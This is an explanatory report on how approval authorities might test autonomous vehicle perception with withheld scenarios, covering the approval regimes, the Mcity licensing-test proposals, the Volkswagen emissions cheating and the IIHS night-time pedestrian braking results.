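# Unannounced scenario testing for approving autonomous vehicle perception systems

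## Approval of automated vehicles and the place of perception in it

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving, without a human driver, in the conditions the developer designed them for. In many countries, a public body must approve a vehicle with such a system before the manufacturer can sell it. Approval includes tests, on a closed track or on public roads, of how well the vehicle detects and responds to its surroundings. Each test follows a scenario, which is a described sequence of traffic events, such as a car cutting in ahead. In unannounced scenario testing, the developer does not know some decisive feature of the test until it takes place.

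The perception system is the part of the vehicle most likely to behave unexpectedly. It consists of the sensors and the software that turns their raw data into an estimate of what surrounds the vehicle. Brakes work in much the same way whatever the car is stopping for, but perception software may handle one motorcycle well and another badly, depending on the light, the angle and the background.

### From the sensor to the brake

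The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2020) divided the work of an automated driving system (ADS) into four functions: sensing, perception, planning and control. An example shows how they follow one another. A system rated to 130 km/h is driving a car on a motorway, and a motorcycle is stationary in the car's lane, 150 metres ahead.

An automated vehicle first has to sense its surroundings, and most carry at least cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses). For a stationary motorcycle, the camera records a small dark patch of pixels, the lidar a handful of points, and the radar an echo with a distance and a closing speed. The closing speed does little to distinguish the motorcycle from crash barriers and road signs, because they are stationary too and their echoes show nearly the same speed.

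Perception software then combines these data, usually using machine learning, and tracks each detected object. Many designs produce an object list, which gives the type, position, size and speed of every nearby road user. The entry for the motorcycle should read roughly: motorcycle, own lane, 150 metres ahead, about two metres long, speed zero. Some designs use other formats, such as a grid map of occupied ground, but *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) treats the object list as the typical form. The object list is also the easiest format to check against reality.

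The list is the planning software's only information about the motorcycle. From it, the software can compute the time to collision. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's rulebook for driverless vehicles, defines this for the straight-line case as the distance to the object divided by the closing speed. At 130 km/h the car covers 36 metres a second, so the time to collision is 4.2 seconds. If the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, which is firm braking on a dry road, it needs 109 metres to stop, plus the 18 metres it travels in the half second between detection and braking. The planner sends the braking command, the control software applies the brakes, and the car stops 23 metres short of the motorcycle.

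### Three ways for perception to be wrong

The margin is thin, and it rests on the object list being right. Hoss and colleagues sort the possible errors into three kinds.

The first kind of error concerns whether an object exists. The list may lack an object that is there (a false negative) or contain one that is not (a false positive, or ghost object). If the motorcycle enters the list only at 100 metres, the car hits it at about 64 km/h, given the same delay and braking. A ghost motorcycle makes the car brake hard when the road ahead is clear, perhaps with a lorry close behind.

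An object may also be on the list with the wrong position, size or speed, which engineers call a state error. Suppose the car detects the stationary motorcycle but lists its speed as 80 km/h. The car is still on course to hit the motorcycle, but the planner computes a closing speed of 50 km/h instead of 130 and a time to collision of nearly 11 seconds instead of 4.2.

The last kind of error is misclassification, as when the software labels a pedestrian as a cyclist. The label matters when the planner has to predict what the object will do next, since a cyclist can cross a lane several times faster than a pedestrian. It may make little difference for an object that never moves.

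These errors are not always visible in how the car drives. A car that stops in time for the motorcycle may have classified it as a small van, or may have braked for a false echo from the barrier beside it. For this reason, Hoss and colleagues report, NHTSA found in a test framework published before 2020 that it was much easier to assess detection and response by examining the perception output as well as the car's path. The output shows at what range the system detected an obstacle and whether it got the type, position and size right.

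Perception is also hard to verify by the usual engineering method of specifying what a component must do and checking that it does it. Nobody has a complete rule for what counts as a pedestrian, so developers supply the concept through examples in a training set. Drawing on earlier work, Hoss and colleagues conclude that perception is therefore not fully verifiable and that testing it is in general incomplete. Any approval test covers only a sample of the possible situations, and no one has a full list of them.

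### Who approves a vehicle

Two legal systems are in use, and they place the test at different points.

Under type approval, which the European Union, Japan and many other countries use, an approval authority certifies a vehicle type before sale. The authority may delegate the examination to a technical service, a test organisation it has designated. In the EU, the manufacturer first files an information document. For an ADS, this describes the operational design domain (the conditions in which the system is meant to work), the sensors and their positions on the vehicle, the safety concept, and how the manufacturer chose its own test scenarios. The authority or its technical service then assesses the system against the technical specifications, and the authority issues a certificate if the system meets them. For most uses, the EU still caps driverless vehicles at 1,500 registrations per type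 each year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began lifting that cap with automated valet parking.

Under a 1958 United Nations agreement, countries recognise one another's type approvals, so a test that one technical service runs on one track can open dozens of markets to a vehicle. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the forum voted on identical rules twice, once under the 1958 agreement and once under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but does not provide for mutual recognition. The 1958 version is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, opened a six-month period for objections, and the rules will stand unless more than a fifth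 of the member countries object.

The United States relies on self-certification, in which the manufacturer certifies that a vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and may then sell it. NHTSA writes the standards and can check compliance afterwards. In a December notice, NHTSA (2020) restated that the test procedures in the standards describe how the agency will run its own checks. In a recent case, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the basis for Tesla's certification of its driverless Cybercab, which lacks traditional human controls, only after Tesla had put the vehicle into commercial service in Austin, Texas. Part of the inquiry is whether Tesla had treated some standards as not applying to an automated vehicle.

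Under self-certification, there is therefore no federal test before sale, announced or unannounced, and no obvious standard for one to apply. In its 2020 consultation, NHTSA thought it might be premature to set a standard for driving competence, because a rule written too early could measure the wrong thing and give an unreliable sense of security. The agency now has eight rulemakings under way to adapt its standards to automated vehicles, naming brake pedals, windscreen wipers, lighting and mirrors as subjects. The new global rules could change this, though slowly. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start its own process for adopting them in whole or in part, and may decline if it gives written notice of the reason.

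### Four kinds of evidence

Whoever makes the decision, the evidence comes from document audits, simulation, track tests and road tests. DGITM's *Use of scenarios to demonstrate the safety of automated road transport systems* (2023), a method paper from the French transport ministry, compares them in detail, following a UN working group's scheme.

An auditor examines how the manufacturer works and what it has designed, checking that it has found the relevant hazards, has a coherent plan for each, and has tested the plan. DGITM considers an audit a much more robust demonstration of overall safety than a limited number of tests. This is fair with respect to breadth, since an audit can cover thousands of situations and a track programme perhaps a few dozen. But most of what the auditor reads comes from the manufacturer, and reading it does not test how a sensor responds to an actual motorcycle.

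Simulation replaces some or all of the physical elements of a test with models. It may run entirely on a computer, or a real sensor or a whole car may interact with a virtual road. It is quick and repeatable, costs little per run, and can cover scenarios too dangerous to stage on a track. Its weakness is that the models may not represent the real world accurately. The usual remedy is to run the same scenario in simulation and on a track and compare the results, so a simulator's credibility depends partly on physical tests.

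Track tests use real vehicles on a closed site, where staff can set the speeds and distances and repeat them. These tests are slow and expensive, and the track's fixed curves and gradients limit what staff can stage.

Road tests put the car in real traffic, with all its variety, but give the tester very little control. For example, a tester cannot and should not place a stationary motorcycle on a live motorway. DGITM notes that road tests do expose the car to problems that the track and the simulator represent poorly, including the limits that light and rain place on perception.

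Unlike the other two, track and road tests expose real sensors to real light and real echoes. Hoss and colleagues argue that simulation can take over much of the testing of parts that are mostly software, but that sensor hardware interacts with its surroundings in ways that are hard to reproduce, so real-world tests "remain pivotal". Their example is close to the motorcycle case. When they wrote their review in 2021, modelling the radar reflections from a motorway guardrail was still a research topic, and even dry, sunny scenes with few road users were hard to model. Simulators may have improved since, but the new UN rules still require manufacturers to show that their simulation tools are credible, and to do the same for their track and road testing, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

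The manufacturer combines this material in a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It sets out claims, with the reasoning and evidence for each. One claim might be that the car detects stationary motorcycles early enough to stop from 130 km/h. The argument would give the distance needed and explain why the sensors should achieve it, and the evidence would include detection ranges from simulation and track runs. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for safety cases, requires any claim of acceptable perception to be based on at least the rates of false negatives and false positives. Hoss and colleagues, who worked from a draft of the standard, observe that it lets the manufacturer decide how to test.

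GlobalAutoRegs reports that, at a March 2026 session of the UN forum, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the global rules relied more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after sale than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The EU's 2022 regulation does prescribe tests, but it supplements them with manufacturer documents because an ADS is too complex for tests alone. In both schemes the manufacturer writes most of the evidence, so a test run by the authority or its technical service is one of the few ways for anyone else to find out directly what the perception system does.

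### What a test track contains

A track for this work resembles a stretch of road without traffic. It has ordinary painted lane markings, because the ADS needs them to hold its position and to work out which lane an object is in. It also has to be long, since a car needs several hundred metres to reach 130 km/h and more distance to approach steadily, brake and run out safely. Some tests need more distance than any straight can provide. DGITM gives the example of a lane-keeping test that must last at least five minutes, which at 130 km/h means almost 11 kilometres, so the testers have to use repeated runs or a closed loop.

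Track tests use the car's real sensors, but most of the other road users are targets, which are soft dummies of a car, motorcycle, cyclist or pedestrian that a car can strike without much damage. Manufacturers design them to look roughly right to a camera and to return roughly the right radar and lidar signals. A moving target rides on a flat, self-propelled platform low enough for the test car to run over. The stationary motorcycle needs no platform but must be positioned exactly. DGITM counts pedestrian mannequins as a limit on how representative a track test can be, and the same caution applies to a foam motorcycle.

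The remaining equipment records what happened in each run. A base station, a satellite receiver at a precisely known point beside the track, broadcasts corrections that let receivers in the test car and on the moving targets fix their positions to within a few centimetres in good conditions. Each vehicle carries a recorder that logs its position and speed against a shared clock. For the motorcycle run, those logs show the true distance between car and target at every instant, and when the car began to brake. To find out when the motorcycle entered the object list, the testers also need a recording from inside the ADS in a format they can read, which the manufacturer normally has to supply.

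## What makes a test unannounced

A test is unannounced if the developer was still unaware of at least one decisive feature when it last had the chance to change the system. A decisive feature is a fact about the test that would have let the developer prepare the car for that test without improving it anywhere else. Developers are always unaware of some details of a test, such as the wind on the day, but most of these are not decisive.

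A developer could prepare in that way for the stationary motorcycle test. The motorcycle's radar echo resembles a crash barrier's, so a system has to be careful about braking for stationary echoes. If the developer knew that the test would take place on a straight road with nothing else near the lane, it could supply a car that brakes for every stationary echo ahead. The car would pass, but on a real motorway it would also brake for sign gantries and bridges.

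### What the tester can withhold

The mildest option is to withhold the test parameters. The developer knows that a motorcycle will stand in the lane, but not the approach speed, the lighting, or the motorcycle's angle and distance from the lane centre. Hiding some of these, such as the approach speed, makes little difference. With the braking and delay assumed earlier, a car doing 130 km/h must have the motorcycle on its object list at 127 metres, and a car doing 100 km/h at 78 metres. A developer who is ready for the top speed is largely ready for lower ones, and already knows the top speed because it is part of the system's rating.

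For perception, the appearance of the target and its background matters more than speed. Izquierdo Gonzalo, Salinas Maldonado and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictive automated driving systems*, reported on trials of their own automated car at a French proving ground. They complained that the dummies had a standard appearance, that only one was on the track at a time, and that the background was empty. A tester who varies the speed but uses the same foam motorcycle and empty background withholds very little information relevant to perception.

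A tester can also withhold the kind of scenario. The developer then knows only that the test will fall within the operational design domain (ODD), and the car may meet a motorcycle, a lost tyre or another car cutting in. The tester can hardly keep more of the scenario secret, because the developer wrote the description of the ODD and knows its limits.

Place and time matter because they affect the target's background and lighting. A scenario description can fit both a dark motorcycle against a pale concrete barrier at noon and the same motorcycle against a low sun, but the camera images will be very different. A developer who knows which track the assessor will use can also hire it beforehand and record the stretch of road used in the test.

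The last thing to withhold from the manufacturer is the choice of vehicle. A manufacturer that picks the car can send one with freshly calibrated sensors, or with software that customers will never get. An assessor could instead take a car from the production line on the day of the test, so that the motorcycle run tests an ordinary car. This requires a production line, and before approval there may be only prototypes.

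A tester can withhold any of these without the others, so tests are unannounced to different degrees. The claim that a car passed an unannounced test is weak without details of what the developer did not know and until what date.

### Four neighbouring ideas

Unannounced tests are most easily confused with randomised ones, in which the tester picks values by chance but may still disclose them. A tester could draw an approach speed at random in January and publish it in February for a test in June. A test can also be unannounced without being randomised, if the tester chooses an awkward angle by judgement and tells nobody. In practice, tests are often both. DGITM favours random sampling of parameters because it helps prevent developers from optimising a system for a known set of cases, though it concedes that more sampling means more work. Sampling can only have this effect if the values are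 drawn after the developer has finished with the software.

In a spot check, an assessor repeats a few of the manufacturer's own tests to verify the reported results. *Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios* (De Gelder and Op den Camp, 2020) describes an approval procedure built around such checks. The manufacturer has already run every scenario the assessor might choose, but the selection is still unannounced if the manufacturer must submit all its results before learning which tests the assessor will repeat.

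A deliberate search for the worst case has a different purpose, which is to find failures. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes several methods, including fuzzing, which disturbs a system at random to see how it breaks. For the motorcycle, a search might try thousands of simulated combinations of angle, paint and sunlight until the detection range drops sharply. Developers can and should run such searches themselves. A worst case can serve as an unannounced test only if the assessor finds it and keeps it secret. This is difficult because, as de Gelder and Op den Camp point out, manufacturers are unlikely to give an assessor a working model of the vehicle. Even if the assessor keeps the case secret, a developer with a good simulator may find it independently.

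A held-out dataset consists of recorded sensor data that developers did not use to build the software. An examiner runs the perception software on the recordings and compares its object list with what was really there. This tests perception directly. It is also an unannounced test if the examiner owns the data and the developer has never had access to it, but not if the developer set the data aside itself. Unlike in a track test, the car's braking cannot change what the sensors record next, and recordings from one maker's cameras and lidar may be of little use with software written for another's.

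### Hard cases

If an authority publishes its list of scenarios but picks the values on the morning of the test, only the values are unannounced. How much this prevents rehearsal depends on the range of values allowed. A developer can rehearse every case if the list allows only three speeds and one dummy, but if it allows any motorcycle at any angle in any light within the ODD, the only sensible preparation is to build a system that detects motorcycles. In a survey of official scenario work, DGITM (2025) mentions a UN effort to settle on about ten "essential" scenarios, common to all use cases and mandatory to test, most of them with their parameters already set. An assessor who ran those exactly as written could withhold little except the date, the place and the car.

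A road test can be unannounced as to place even when the developer's engineer is in the car. Suppose an authority picks a motorway route, tells nobody, and gives directions from the back seat while the engineer sits in front as safety driver. If the software is locked, the engineer learns each turn too late to adapt the system to it. The test would no longer be unannounced if the engineer could change settings from a laptop, or alert a colleague elsewhere who could. The authority also needs enough roads to choose from, since a developer can map the only motorway near the test centre in advance. Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues consider open-road tests less prone than track tests to overfitting, which is tuning a system so closely to a test that its results do not carry over to real traffic. However, they warn that overfitting is possible with any test method when developers know the test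 area beforehand.

Track tests require some notice, because staff must know where to stand and how the run will end before a car drives towards a target at 130 km/h. The test remains unannounced as long as the information does not reach people who can still change the system, so a safety driver who works for the technical service can know everything. If the developer's team has to agree to the scenario, the team will learn what kind of scenario to expect, but the assessor can ask them to agree to limits instead of a particular test. These might be a top speed, soft targets only, a clear run-off area, and a list of twenty scenarios from which the assessor will run four.

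Reuse of a scenario is harder to control. After the first applicant's motorcycle run, the car may well hold a full sensor recording of it in the form its developer needs for training. If the car fails and comes back for another test, the scenario is no longer unannounced for that developer, though it still is unannounced for a second applicant who has heard nothing about it. But knowledge of the scenario can spread when two manufacturers buy perception software from the same supplier or when engineers change jobs, so an authority that uses a scenario many times should assume that it has leaked.

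The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (2025) has asked the US transport department to set up a public national registry of rare and dangerous situations, mostly near-misses, each stored in a form that others can reproduce. The registry would be a good source of realistic scenarios, but to keep a test unannounced, an assessor would have to withhold the choice of entry or alter its details.

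### Proposals for a driving test for machines

Human driving tests are partly unannounced. Learners know which skills the examiner will look for, but not what the traffic will do. Several researchers, most of them at the University of Michigan, have proposed something similar for automated vehicles.

In *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Sivak and Schoettle (2015) made an early argument for a licensing test. They reasoned that because sensors, maps and software differ between manufacturers, performance on the road will differ too, as it does between people. They wanted the test to cover visual pattern recognition, such as recognising a fallen power line or a flooded road. American examiners do not test this in people, presumably because everyone is good at it. Sivak and Schoettle rejected the usual reason for giving young drivers graduated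 licences, which is that driving by day makes a person better at driving by night. A machine either has the hardware and software for night driving or lacks them. But they thought a provisional licence could be useful if a manufacturer chose to exclude conditions such as darkness and snow until a later version could handle them.

Under this proposal the developer would know the test conditions because it would have declared them. Crowe (2015), in *Should Self-Driving Cars Have to Pass Road Tests?*, adds that the test would apply to each new model, not every car, which leaves open who would pick the car to be tested. Sivak and Schoettle set no rule on whether to keep the test's content secret. They observed that all the mileage Google had disclosed came from two areas for which it had detailed maps, and wondered how its cars would do elsewhere. That is a good reason to withhold the test location,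 although they did not propose doing so.

Secrecy about values enters with Peng (2019), in *Mcity ABC Test*. Mcity is the university's test centre, a mock town with its own junctions and roundabouts, and Peng was then its director. Existing tests of driver assistance fixed both the scenario and the exact speeds, and Peng objected that developers could tune their systems to pass while the results indicated very little about safety at other values. In a crash test this hardly matters, because damage rises steadily with speed. An automated system may respond less predictably, so a pass at one speed is weak evidence about the next. The concept has three parts:

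- Accelerated evaluation covers car following, lane changes and left turns, which between them account for seven of the ten most common crash situations. The testers start from recorded human driving and shift it towards the aggressive and risky end.
- Behaviour competence covers a wider range of ordinary driving. Mcity compiled 50 scenarios, cut them to 35 that suited its site, and found that 16 were enough for slow shuttles.
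- Corner cases lie at the edge of the ODD, such as a car at its top speed with the most obstructed view and a pedestrian running across. Others aim at a known weakness, such as a black car on a dark night for a system that relies on cameras.

The tester would draw the exact values at random within set limits. To keep this fair, every vehicle would get the same mix of difficulty, for instance 30 cut-ins with equal numbers of "5-point" and "4-point" questions. A developer would know the scenarios, the site and the possible locations on it, because Peng published them with the list of 35, but would not know the values. The corner cases are easier to predict, because they are deterministic and a developer can work out the extremes of its own ODD. The University of Michigan's *First demonstration of Mcity’s test concept for highly automated vehicles* (2021) records the first public trial, held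 that June.

By late 2023 Mcity was using a two-part programme, which the University of Michigan's *Automated shuttle planned for Detroit starts safety testing at Mcity* (2023) describes as a "Driver's License Test" of basic competence and a "Driving Intelligence Test" in dangerous traffic. Henry Liu, Peng's successor as director, then called for a national test. *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver’s test like humans* (Krisher, 2024) reports that Liu wanted it to check whether a vehicle can turn left without a green arrow, halt at a stop sign, and yield to a small pedestrian. Any developer would expect an examiner to check these skills, so the choice of skills is not secret.

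In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe a licensing test with 14 urban scenarios. For each scenario, they calculate how hard the car must brake or accelerate to avoid a crash, and grade the risk by comparison with human drivers. For cut-ins, the comparison comes from 11,701 recorded examples. They then divide the possible speeds and distances into cells, drop the trivial and impossible ones, and test the centre of each remaining cell, which gives 46 cut-in cases. They run every case three times, and a single collision fails the vehicle.

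The University of Minnesota's *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles*, a notice for a talk by Liu, describes the licensing test as using "random scenario generation". The published method looks less random, because the centre of a cell is a fixed point. A developer with the method and the traffic data could probably reconstruct most of the values. Liu and colleagues also call the test a black-box one, meaning that the examiner needs no knowledge of the car's software. The term does not limit what the developer knows about the test.

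Less of the Driving Intelligence Test is known in advance. The car drives laps of a known route, but the behaviour of the surrounding traffic changes at random on every lap, partly to make the test harder to game. Liu and colleagues tried it on Autoware, an open-source driving system that had passed 6 of the 14 licensing scenarios. Over about 3,500 simulated runs, Autoware crashed roughly 1,000 times as often per mile as an average human driver. These runs did not test perception, because the team fed the true positions of the other vehicles straight into the driving software. Mcity can instead add virtual vehicles to the camera images, which would test perception, though not of real vehicles. The trials that did depend on a car's own sensors were ten licensing runs on the track, all of which a Tesla passed against a dummy car and a dummy child.

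Who runs the test also affects what the developer knows. In The Hill's *Autonomous vehicles should have to pass a driver's test*, Liu and Mcity's managing director, Greg McGuire, wrote that the library has roughly 50 tests and that industry or third parties could use the method at any suitable site. Manufacturers would pass the test and then self-certify. A manufacturer that runs the licensing test on itself knows everything about it. Liu and McGuire also report that several commercial systems showed faults in the test that their developers needed to correct. Finding those faults is useful, but a second attempt at the same cases is no longer unannounced. The programme is still a proposal. Mcity (2026) reports that Liu presented it to a congressional subcommittee in February as a blueprint for third-party assessment.

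The procedure of de Gelder and Op den Camp is closer to type approval. An authority sets the requirements and makes the decision. The applicant, usually the developer or operator, drafts the tests. An independent assessor, who corresponds to the technical service, compares the draft with a broader outline of what the ODD requires and sends it back if something important is missing. The applicant then runs the tests, largely in simulation, and reports only a grade for each (fail, acceptable, fair or good), so it does not have to reveal how the system works.

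Once the grades are available, the assessor chooses which tests to repeat with the real vehicle. It repeats tests for which the applicant gave no result, tests whose results look inconsistent, and some others only as spot checks. In a made-up example with 14 tests, the assessor repeats six and gets a worse result than the applicant in three of them, including one outright fail.

The developer in this scheme wrote most of the tests and knows nearly everything about them except which ones the assessor will select. That should discourage false grades, since the assessor may repeat any test, but it offers little protection against tuning the car to the tests. If the developer had prepared the car for a motorcycle at the agreed angle in the agreed light, the motorcycle would appear on the object list both in the applicant's simulation and on the assessor's track, so the two results would match.

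## Whether withheld scenarios give a truer result

The case for keeping a test from the developer has three premises:

- Developers can tune a system to tests they know.
- Performance gained by tuning need not carry over to other situations.
- A test that the developer does not know is harder to tune for.

If these premises hold, a pass in a withheld test is better evidence of how the car will behave on the road than a pass in a published one. The conclusion also requires a condition missing from the premises, that the withheld test resembles real driving at least as closely as the published one does.

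Tuning a system for a known test is not always dishonest. At one extreme, software detects a test and behaves differently during it. At the other, an engineer spends the month before approval improving detection of the foam motorcycle, because the assessor will put one on the track. The engineer has broken no rule, and may even have made the car slightly better at detecting real motorcycles.

### Tuning to a known test

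The best evidence that carmakers tune to known tests comes from exhaust emissions. For decades regulators measured these in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a published pattern of speeds. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected the test. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the agency's notice, which lists the software's inputs as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, and the air pressure. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emission controls fully on only during the test, and in normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that 11 million vehicles worldwide had such software.

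The official tests had not detected the problem. Krisher and Daly (2015) reported for the Associated Press that researchers at West Virginia University found it by measuring emissions on the road, and that critics had called the EPA's procedures predictable.

Volkswagen's software is an extreme case and is not evidence that any ADS developer has done the same. Carbon dioxide figures are probably a better guide to ordinary behaviour. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU’s response to the “dieselgate” scandal* (2019) cites an estimate that the official figures for new European cars fell by almost 31% between 2001 and 2016, while emissions on the road fell by only 9%. Some manufacturers had used every freedom the old laboratory test allowed, such as adjusting the brakes, choosing the tyre pressure and disconnecting the alternator. National authorities also looked for cheating, but by 2018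 they had found no illegal device or practice behind the carbon dioxide gap, according to Clairotte, Valverde and colleagues (2018) in *Joint Research Centre 2017 light-duty vehicles emissions testing*, a report from the European Commission's research centre. Legal tuning to a fixed procedure may therefore account for a good part of the gap.

### Whether the gains carry over

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, introduced a crash test in which a barrier strikes the outer quarter of the car's front on the driver's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* records that 13 manufacturers then changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these earned a good rating afterwards. In 2016 IIHS ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Only one performed as well on that side,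 and the others were rated from poor to acceptable. The published test had made cars safer, but much of the gain was limited to the side the barrier hit.

A more recent IIHS study of perception tested driver assistance, in which a person drives and the car brakes only in an emergency, so it is indirect evidence about an ADS. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three small SUVs at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road in the dark. They varied the dummy's clothing, the street lighting, the side the dummy came from and, in two cases, the headlights, for 26 conditions in total. They ran each condition up to three times, stopping early if two runs in a row gave a clear result.

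The cars hit the dummy in 59% of the 167 runs, but the average hides a large difference between models. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of its 55 runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88% of 59. The Subaru Forester hit it once in 53. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed for each combination of clothing and lighting. These are the results with dipped headlights and some street lighting, where 100% means that the car stopped in time and 20 lux is the level the US government recommends for crossings:

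| Car and street lighting | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips on black | White clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester, 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester, 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

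In the institute's regular test, the dummy wears a black shirt and blue trousers. In the night-time version of that test, the Honda had earned "advanced" and the Subaru "superior", the top rating. The Mazda had no night rating. Most tellingly, at 20 lux the Mazda slowed by 84% for a dummy in plain black, but did not slow at all when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints. Roadworkers wear similar strips to make themselves more noticeable to drivers.

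These results don't prove that Honda or Mazda tuned their software to the standard dummy. The Honda also failed to slow for plain black clothing on an unlit road with dipped headlights, so darkness alone was enough to make it fail. Kidd and Spivey suggest only that the strips may have broken up the human outline, and that the specifications for test dummies "may encourage narrow design". The Subaru also shows that a car developed when tests are published can do well outside them. But a test with only one outfit could not have distinguished the Subaru from a car that recognises only that outfit.

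Later work by the American motoring organisation AAA is consistent with this. In its trials, also at 25 mph (40 km/h) on a closed course, cars avoided the dummy in none of the night-time runs in 2019 and in 60% of them in 2025 (Carrier Management, 2025). High-visibility clothing still had unpredictable effects. It helped some cars, while others lost the pedestrian completely, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*.

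Streetsblog USA's *Alarming Report Shows That Two Auto Braking Systems Can't See People* (2025) reports that Honda promised to analyse the IIHS results and called the trials "non-standard". Honda did not elaborate, but its remark suggests the objection that nobody told the manufacturer the car would have to handle a withheld scenario. This objection has some force for driver assistance, where no one promises that the system will detect every pedestrian, but much less for an ADS, because the developer has declared an ODD. An ODD that includes motorways at night includes a breakdown mechanic in reflective clothing. An authority can publish the requirement to detect people on the road in time to stop without disclosing what they will wear in the test.

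### When a lower score has another cause

A drop in scores between a published test and a withheld one can have causes other than tuning, as a well-known experiment in image recognition illustrates.

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to compare recognition software. Because they often adjusted their programs to score better on the same photographs, many suspected that the results had become inflated. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took pictures from the same website and period, and had paid online workers check the labels in the same way. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new set, with one of the best programs dropping from 83% to 72%.

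Recht and colleagues split such a fall into three parts:

old score − new score = gain from tuning to the old test + difference in difficulty + chance

With 10,000 photographs, chance could account for about one point. To separate the other two causes, the team compared programs from different years. Later programs had been adjusted more times to the old photographs, so tuning should have made them lose the most, but they lost slightly less than earlier ones. Each point of improvement on the old set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the programs hardly changed. The team concluded that tuning was an unlikely explanation and that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate photographs, the programs scored almost exactly as they had on the old set.

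*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) examines why the careful copy made by Recht's team came out harder than the original. Recht's team had matched the two sets on the share of workers who agreed that a photograph fitted its label, but they had estimated that share from only about ten workers per photograph. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the problem with a pile of fair coins and a pile of coins that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times, a few of the fair ones will show ten heads and appear to match the trick coins. Similarly, some of the new photographs had seemed easy by luck. After new measurements and a correction for this bias, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point fall remained unexplained. Tuning might be responsible for some of that remainder, but not for the rest of the fall.

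Other evidence from machine learning is mixed, though most of it suggests that tuning has a small effect. On Kaggle, a website for prediction contests, entrants see their scores on one part of the test data throughout the contest, while a separate part, used only once, decides the final ranking. Roelofs et al. (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores across 120 contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) concludes that entrants can easily overfit to the score they see. However, half of the contests it plots are those with the largest gaps between the two scores, so they show that overfitting happens, but the 2019 paper is a better guide to how often.

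These results weaken the case for withholding tests, but they apply only partly to a test track. ImageNet's test set has tens of thousands of photographs of a thousand kinds of object, so a change that raises the score will usually be a real improvement. A developer preparing for one model of foam motorcycle on one stretch of tarmac can much more easily raise the score without improving anything else. Researchers also mainly want to know which program is better, and they could still learn that from the old photographs. An approval authority needs to know whether a car is good enough, so a drop from 83% to 72% matters whatever its cause.

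The experiment does bear directly on the objection that withheld tests treat applicants unequally. If one manufacturer draws a pale motorcycle at noon and another draws a dark one at dusk, the second faces a harder test. The usual reply is to draw from a pool of equally hard scenarios. Peng's proposal at Mcity, with its fixed mix of easier and harder cut-ins, is a version of this. But an assessor who judges difficulty from two or three trial runs will repeat the mistake with the coins. Some scenarios will enter the pool as easy because the trial car happened to do well that day, and later applicants will find them harder than labelled. Fresh trial runs of the chosen scenarios would reveal most of these errors but would add to the testing.

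A harder problem is that a scenario's difficulty depends on the car. In the IIHS results at 10 lux, the white outfit was much easier than the reflective jacket for the Honda (95% against 0%) but harder for the Mazda (33% against 58%). An authority can deal with this by giving every applicant some scenarios of each kind, or by using the same withheld set for all applicants in one round. It can also record every parameter and disclose the record afterwards, so that an applicant who suspects unfair treatment can check what the others faced.

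### What happened when regulators withheld tests

A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told all manufacturers that it would run additional tests and not describe them. *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal* (Cook, 2015) quotes Chris Grundler, the official responsible, as saying, "They don't need to know." The agency also warned that certification would now take longer.

EPA's *Learn About FCA Violations* describes the results. The new tests exposed defeat devices, the legal term for such software, in Volkswagen's 3.0-litre diesels. They also led to allegations about some 101,000 Fiat Chrysler diesels, in which the agency found at least eight undeclared software functions. Fiat Chrysler settled the case in 2019. The agency had certified all these vehicles based on the standard procedure. It also found through the withheld tests that the vast majority of manufacturers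 complied.

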